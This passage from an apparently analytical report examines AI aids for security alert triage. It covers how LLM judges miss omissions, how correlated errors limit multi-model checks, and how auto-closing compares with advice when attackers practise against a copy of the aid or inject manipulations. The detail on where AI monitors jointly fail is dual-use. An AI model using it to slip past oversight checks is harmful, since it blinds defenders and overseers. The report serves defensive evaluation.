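An aid can also mislead a second check by leaving something out. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, for example, some manipulated summaries of security logs omitted the attack entirely. A second AI that reads only the summary cannot detect the omission, and one that also has the original logs may miss it too.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in the notes that AI writes for doctors from recorded consultations. They created 500 pairs of notes that differed in one fact, and had eight versions of an AI judge read the transcript and assess both notes. Counting ties as half, the judges rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact (guessing would give 50%).

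Asking the judge eight times, or rewording the question, did not make it a usable detector of omissions. Two versions of the judge had the same weakness when they used a model from another family. Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but most omissions still got through. This procedure flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the complete ones. A single-prompt version flagged 37% and 6%, respectively.

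A narrow question can cause an AI to omit important findings. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding. GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in 8% of the cases when told to assess the nodule in detail, and in practically all of them when told to report everything significant. In another test with 24 cases, a separate AI critic with an open-ended task restored every finding that the first answer had left out.

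Shin's result seems to contradict Fox and colleagues' finding that judges did badly when asked only whether anything was missing. The difficulty of the material may explain the difference. Shin's cases were built around one dramatic finding, whereas Fox and colleagues' transcripts typically contained 25 or more important facts. A security investigation with hundreds of log entries is probably more like the transcripts.

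### Models from different vendors

Models from different vendors may still miss the same attacks, and ALERT-BENCH offers a small example. Tsegai and colleagues ran their new system on GPT-4.1 and on Qwen3.5 9B, an open model from Alibaba, and each version missed four of the 54 attack alerts in the smaller test. The two versions gave different verdicts on only two of the 300 alerts. They must therefore have missed at least three of the same attack alerts, so a team that used both would have caught at most one more than with either alone.

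Larger studies express this overlap as a number of independent votes. If the errors of n models have an average correlation r, their combined verdict is about as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models at the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

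When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The 9.1% figure probably overstates the problem, because Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

Other panels give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models were worth 3.5 independent votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 AI judges of product data were worth about 2.6. The benefit of mixing vendors varies. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families, and the panel did better than any single judge. In Kohli's study, the three most similar pairs all came from different vendors, and the panel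 did no better than its best member.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, which is closer to a joint miss. They trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly.

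The effect was small because how often two checks fail together depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of threats and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. By the covariance formula for joint misses, 4.2% of threats get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving both miss rates reduces it to 2.0%. A second model whose errors are less correlated with the first's but more frequent could therefore let more threats through. These figures describe ordinary threats, but an attacker would look for cases that both models miss.

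The best counter-evidence comes from security logs. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on logs of attacks and ordinary activity. The models rarely raised the same false alarms. There were 350 false alarms that only one or two models raised, and just 19 that four or more raised. Anand and colleagues did not compare misses, and the alert-triage task produced hardly any, partly because the two Google models flagged about 80% of the harmless log segments.

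A team can remove most of these scattered false alarms by escalating only what several models flag, but it will then miss attacks that too few of them flag. Letting any one model escalate an alert is safer, but each additional model adds its own false alarms to the queue, so an already overloaded team could not add many models.

### Which differences help

Giving the second check a fresh context seems to help a little. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A review in a new session that contained only the finished work did better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there, and it found only 27% of the errors. In ALERT-BENCH, too, separating the roles reduced false alarms but did not catch any of the missed attacks.

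A person may add more independence than another model. Kohli estimated that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models' answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-written messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only a quarter to a third of each.

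These comparisons show that people differ more from one another than models do, but not how often a person and an AI miss the same threat, which a security team needs to know. Having analysts re-read cases without seeing the AI's verdict would preserve as much of their independence as possible.

Of the ways a second check can differ from the first, using different evidence has the best support, particularly when the check has to compare a specific claim with the original material. This helped one of the two models in Liu and Gao's final test and improved the detection of missing facts in Fox and colleagues' study. The form of the evidence can also matter. When Anand and colleagues gave the same models both raw and condensed logs of the same events, only one of 75 false alarms appeared with both. They did not test whether misses differed as much.

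Asking another model whether it agrees is therefore a weak check for a security team, even if the model comes from a different vendor. It is better for the second check to verify the reason for closing the alert, using records that the attacker cannot write, because otherwise both checks can still fail on the same alert.

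## A worked comparison of ordinary and chosen threats

The harm from an aid's mistakes depends on how often it makes them and on what people would have caught without it. Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent gives enough numbers for a rough calculation. The result is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it combines measured rates with assumptions that nobody has tested together.

### Miss rates for three arrangements

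Let s be the share of attacks that the aid passes as harmless, either by error or because an attacker manipulated it. Unaided analysts in Bono's trial missed 21% of threats, and the calculation uses that rate for a team that reads everything without an aid, whatever the value of s.

Analysts who saw the aid's verdicts missed 12% of the threats it had correctly called malicious and 46% of those with a planted "harmless" verdict. For a team that reads everything with the aid's advice, this gives:

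miss rate with advice = 12% × (1 − s) + 46% × s = 12% + 34% × s

With auto-closing, nobody reads the attacks that the aid passes, so the team misses all of them:

miss rate with auto-closing = 12% × (1 − s) + 100% × s = 12% + 88% × s

| Share of attacks the aid passes (s) | No aid | Advice | Auto-closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 18.8% | 29.6% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 29% | 56% |
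| 1 | 21% | 46% | 100% |

An aid starts to do more harm than good when its column passes 21%. For advice, 34% × s equals the 9 points between 12% and 21% when s is about 0.26. For auto-closing, 88% × s equals those 9 points when s is about 0.10.

Ordinary and chosen threats differ only in their value of s. Microsoft's internal figure for ordinary emails is about 0.2, which is already above the break-even point for auto-closing. On network alerts, Tsegai and colleagues measured 0.40 for the best of five common designs and 0.03 for their own. With auto-closing, those values would give miss rates of about 48% and 15%, so the design of the aid can determine whether auto-closing helps or hurts, even without an attacker.

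For chosen threats, the most successful injections in Pandey and Bhujang's tests worked 68% of the time without defences and 26% of the time with the best ones. If those rates applied to emails, auto-closing would miss 72% of attacks without defences and 35% with the best ones, and advice would miss 35% and 21% respectively. Newer models would probably resist most of those injections, but perhaps not false evidence.

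An attacker who practises on a good copy of the aid, and sends only what got past it, can push s close to 1.

The *concentration of risk* is the widening gap between how well a system handles ordinary threats and how well it handles chosen ones. If s is 0.2 for ordinary threats and 1 for chosen ones, the gap is 70 percentage points with auto-closing and 27 with advice. Having people read everything, as they do with advice, removes more than half the gap, even when the aid's verdict misleads them.

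### How firm the break-even points are

The break-even points are sensitive to small changes in the trial's numbers. Bono also reports how often the control group missed particular kinds of threat. Weighted by the mix of threats in the trial's queues, those miss rates average 17.8%, not 21%. Using 17.8% lowers the break-even points to 0.17 for advice and 0.07 for auto-closing. After adjusting for experience, however, Bono estimates that an error-free aid would raise the share of threats caught by 13 percentage points instead of 9, which would raise the break-even points to 0.38 and 0.15.

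The advice column also assumes that planted errors can stand in for real attacks. Bono made sure the false explanations didn't obviously conflict with the emails, but they were generic. If an attacker fooled the aid, its explanation would be about that particular email, and analysts might then miss more than 46%. The auto-closing formula doesn't use the 46% figure, so its break-even point is unaffected.

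A more serious assumption for both arrangements is that unaided analysts would catch 79% of the attacks that fool the aid. If they caught only 40%, the break-even point for auto-closing would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. If they caught none, auto-closing could never be worse than having no aid.

The 21% is probably too low for a real queue, because a fifth of the emails in the trial were malicious. Bono argues that this share should not have changed the control group's expectations much, but rarity matters in similar tasks. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that when 2% of images contain a target instead of 50%, people look at fewer objects in each image and detect a smaller share of the targets.

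Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, considered whether an attacker could exploit this effect in email by targeting the human operator's attention instead of the software. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reports that their experiment compared groups whose email was 20%, 5% and 1% malicious. If rarity raised the unaided miss rate to 40%, auto-closing would break even at about 0.32. Rarity should affect the 12% much less, since an aid that sorts well leaves analysts with a pile in which real threats are common.

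The calculation also treats each attack as a single email and counts only misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 items a day with 10 attacks, analysts as suspicious as Bono's control group would raise about 360 false alarms a day, compared with about 53 with auto-closing. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) simulates triage with a missed attack weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. With that weighting, auto-closing would be better even if it missed all ten attacks. It would be worse only if a miss did more harm than about 39 false alarms, but a successful intrusion can easily do that.

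### When people leave most of the queue unread

So far the aid has been competing with a team that reads everything. If an unaided team reads only a share q of its queue, chosen at random, it misses every attack in the unread part and 21% of those in the rest:

miss rate without an aid = 100% − 79% × q

In the Vectra AI survey, 63% of alerts went unaddressed, so q is 37%. At that rate the team misses about 71% of attacks, and auto-closing is worse only if s is above about 0.67. This assumes that the team still has time to read everything the aid flags. The table also includes two other estimates of the unread share, 28% from Prophet Security and roughly half from Fuchs.

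| Share of the queue read | Attacks missed without an aid | Auto-closing is worse if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 0.10 |
| 72% | 43% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 61% | 0.55 |
| 37% | 71% | 0.67 |

The dispute between the first two views therefore depends largely on two numbers, s and q. An aid that misses half of all attacks would do serious harm to a team that reads its whole queue, but would modestly help one that reads 37% of it.

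The value of q is poorly known. The 37% comes from a vendor's survey and covers alerts of all kinds, not just reported emails.

Strictly, the formula should use the share of *attacks* that people read, which may differ a lot from the share of alerts they read. A team that opens 37% of its alerts but chooses well might read 80% of the attacks, and auto-closing would then be worse if s were above about 0.28. If an attacker triggers only alerts too low in severity for the team to open, the share falls to zero, and no aid could do worse.

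Advice also loses much of its advantage when the queue is too long for the team to read in full. Advised analysts in Bono's trial took 11% less time per email, but that difference could easily be chance, so advice alone would not get a team through many more items. Suppose the team can read 370 of 1,000 items and starts with the 108 that the aid flags. It then has time for 262 of the other 892, or 29%. If the aid had passed an attack, the team would have a 29% chance of opening it and, having opened it, a 54% chance of catching it. The team would therefore miss 84% of such attacks, compared with 71% if it picked items at random. This arrangement becomes worse than having no aid when s reaches about 0.8, which an attacker who can practise might achieve.

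### The same calculation at airports

Airport security has faced a similar choice. In the United States, a computer system selected some passengers for a thorough search and gave everyone else only basic screening. In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) calculated an attacker's chance of boarding with a weapon from how often the system flags a terrorist, how often it picks unflagged passengers at random, and how well each level of screening detects weapons.

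In one example, the system flags a terrorist 60% of the time, basic screening detects 20% of plots, the thorough search given to flagged passengers detects 85%, and there are no random searches. The attacker's chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%, or 41%. Critics of the system had pointed out that terrorists could take trial flights to find out which of them it flagged, then send someone it did not. That person would succeed 80% of the time.

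Martonosi and Barnett replied that trial flights can also discourage an attack. Suppose a lone terrorist will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. If a trial flight shows that the system flags him, his chance is 15% and he gives up. He attacks only in the 40% of cases where he isn't flagged, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32%.

This reassurance probably doesn't extend to email. The critics' argument works only if attackers have an unlimited supply of people whom the system judges independently, and Martonosi and Barnett reasonably doubted that terrorist groups do. But an email attacker whose draft fails against a private copy of the system can write another. Deterrence may still matter where attackers lose something by failing. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* concludes from an economic model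 that an intrusion detection system benefits a firm only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. The miss-rate formulas don't account for the effect of deterrence on how many people attack.

Martonosi and Barnett also found, more usefully for triage, that improving the basic screening of all passengers by a given amount helps more than improving the selection of suspicious ones by the same amount. Under auto-closing, people do no basic screening. If a simple check that didn't rely on the aid caught 20% of the attacks the aid passed, the miss rate at an s of 1 would fall from 100% to 80%. Reading the flagged items better would not help at that s, because none of the attacks would be among them.

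The airport case also gives reason for caution about estimates of s. One study put the chance that the system would flag a terrorist at 90% to 96%. The 11 September 2001 hijackers had made trial runs, and on the day an earlier version of the system flagged 6 of the 19, or 32%.

### Re-reading a sample of closed items

Suppose a team has a random 5% of closed emails re-read blind, and the reader recognises 83% of the attacks among them, as Bono's control group did with the planted misses.

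The chance of catching any one closed attack is 5% × 83%, or about 4%. If the attacker sends twenty, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0415)²⁰, or about 57%. A reader who sees the aid's verdict catches only 54% of the attacks in the sample, which lowers the chance of catching at least one of the twenty to about 42%.

Such a sample does almost nothing to stop an individual attack. At an s of 1, it lowers the miss rate only from 100% to about 96%, so it offers little protection against an attacker who needs to get in only once. It is useful for revealing that the aid has a blind spot, but on average the first attack caught would be the 24th one closed, or the 37th if the reader saw the verdicts. In the 1,000-item example, the team would read about 45 emails a day in addition to the 108 that the aid flagged.

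Organisations that share an aid could do better together. If an attacker sends one email to each of twenty organisations and each re-reads 5% of its closed items, the chance that at least one notices is the same 57%. The others benefit only if that organisation or the vendor warns them in time.

These figures assume that attackers cannot predict which items the team will re-read, and that the reader stays alert even though very few closed emails are malicious. If that rarity lowered the reader's detection rate from 83% to 50%, the chance of catching at least one of twenty would fall to about 40%, slightly below the figure for a reader who sees the verdict.

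### What an organisation would need to measure

To replace the borrowed numbers with its own, an organisation would have to measure:

1. misses among the items the aid closes, which give s for ordinary threats
2. how often its own red team gets an attack closed, which gives s for chosen threats
3. performance with the aid switched off, including how many attacks people open as well as how many they recognise

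Lawyers have a well-developed method for checking ordinary misses. In large lawsuits, software screens the documents that might be relevant and excludes most of them, and the other side wants to know what it missed. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered parties that used such software to have an expert re-read 3,000 documents: 500 that the review had identified as relevant, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. The parties had to mix the documents and hide which group each came from and how it had been classified.

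The parties then scaled up the number of relevant documents in each sample to the size of the pile it came from. For triage, the same calculation would be:

share of attacks caught = attacks found ÷ (attacks found + attacks analysts dismissed + attacks the aid closed)

Maura Grossman, the special master in that case, explains the limits of sampling in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020). If a reviewer finds nothing relevant in a sample of 1,600 excluded documents, one can be 95% confident that no more than 0.23% of all excluded documents are relevant. The 1,000-item example produces about 26,800 closed items a month, so the same limit would allow about 62 missed attacks. With 300 attacks a month, s could still be 0.2, twice the break-even point for auto-closing.

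To rule out an s above 0.10, the team would have to re-read about 3,300 of the month's closed items without finding an attack, assuming the reader never overlooks one. With only 30 attacks a month, it would have to re-read more closed items than there are. Grossman and Cormack warn that sampling cannot give a reasonable estimate of something very rare. They also warn against relying on the percentage of excluded items that turn out to be relevant. When attacks are rare, that percentage is as misleading as overall accuracy.

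A red team avoids the problem of rarity because it knows what it sent. By the same statistical standard, about 35 independent attacks with none closed would rule out an s above 0.10. The result holds only for attackers no better than the red team, so the testers should get to practise on a copy of the aid first. Twenty variations on one trick would also be much weaker evidence than twenty different tricks.

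Measuring unaided performance also requires planted threats, which airports have long used. Many airports project stored X-ray images of weapons onto passengers' bags and record how often screeners notice. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of these images. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray and only 8% of those with a bag.

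A security team that reused last year's malicious emails as tests could make the same mistake. If its analysts learned to recognise the tests, the team would overestimate both what they catch without the aid and what a blind re-reader would find.
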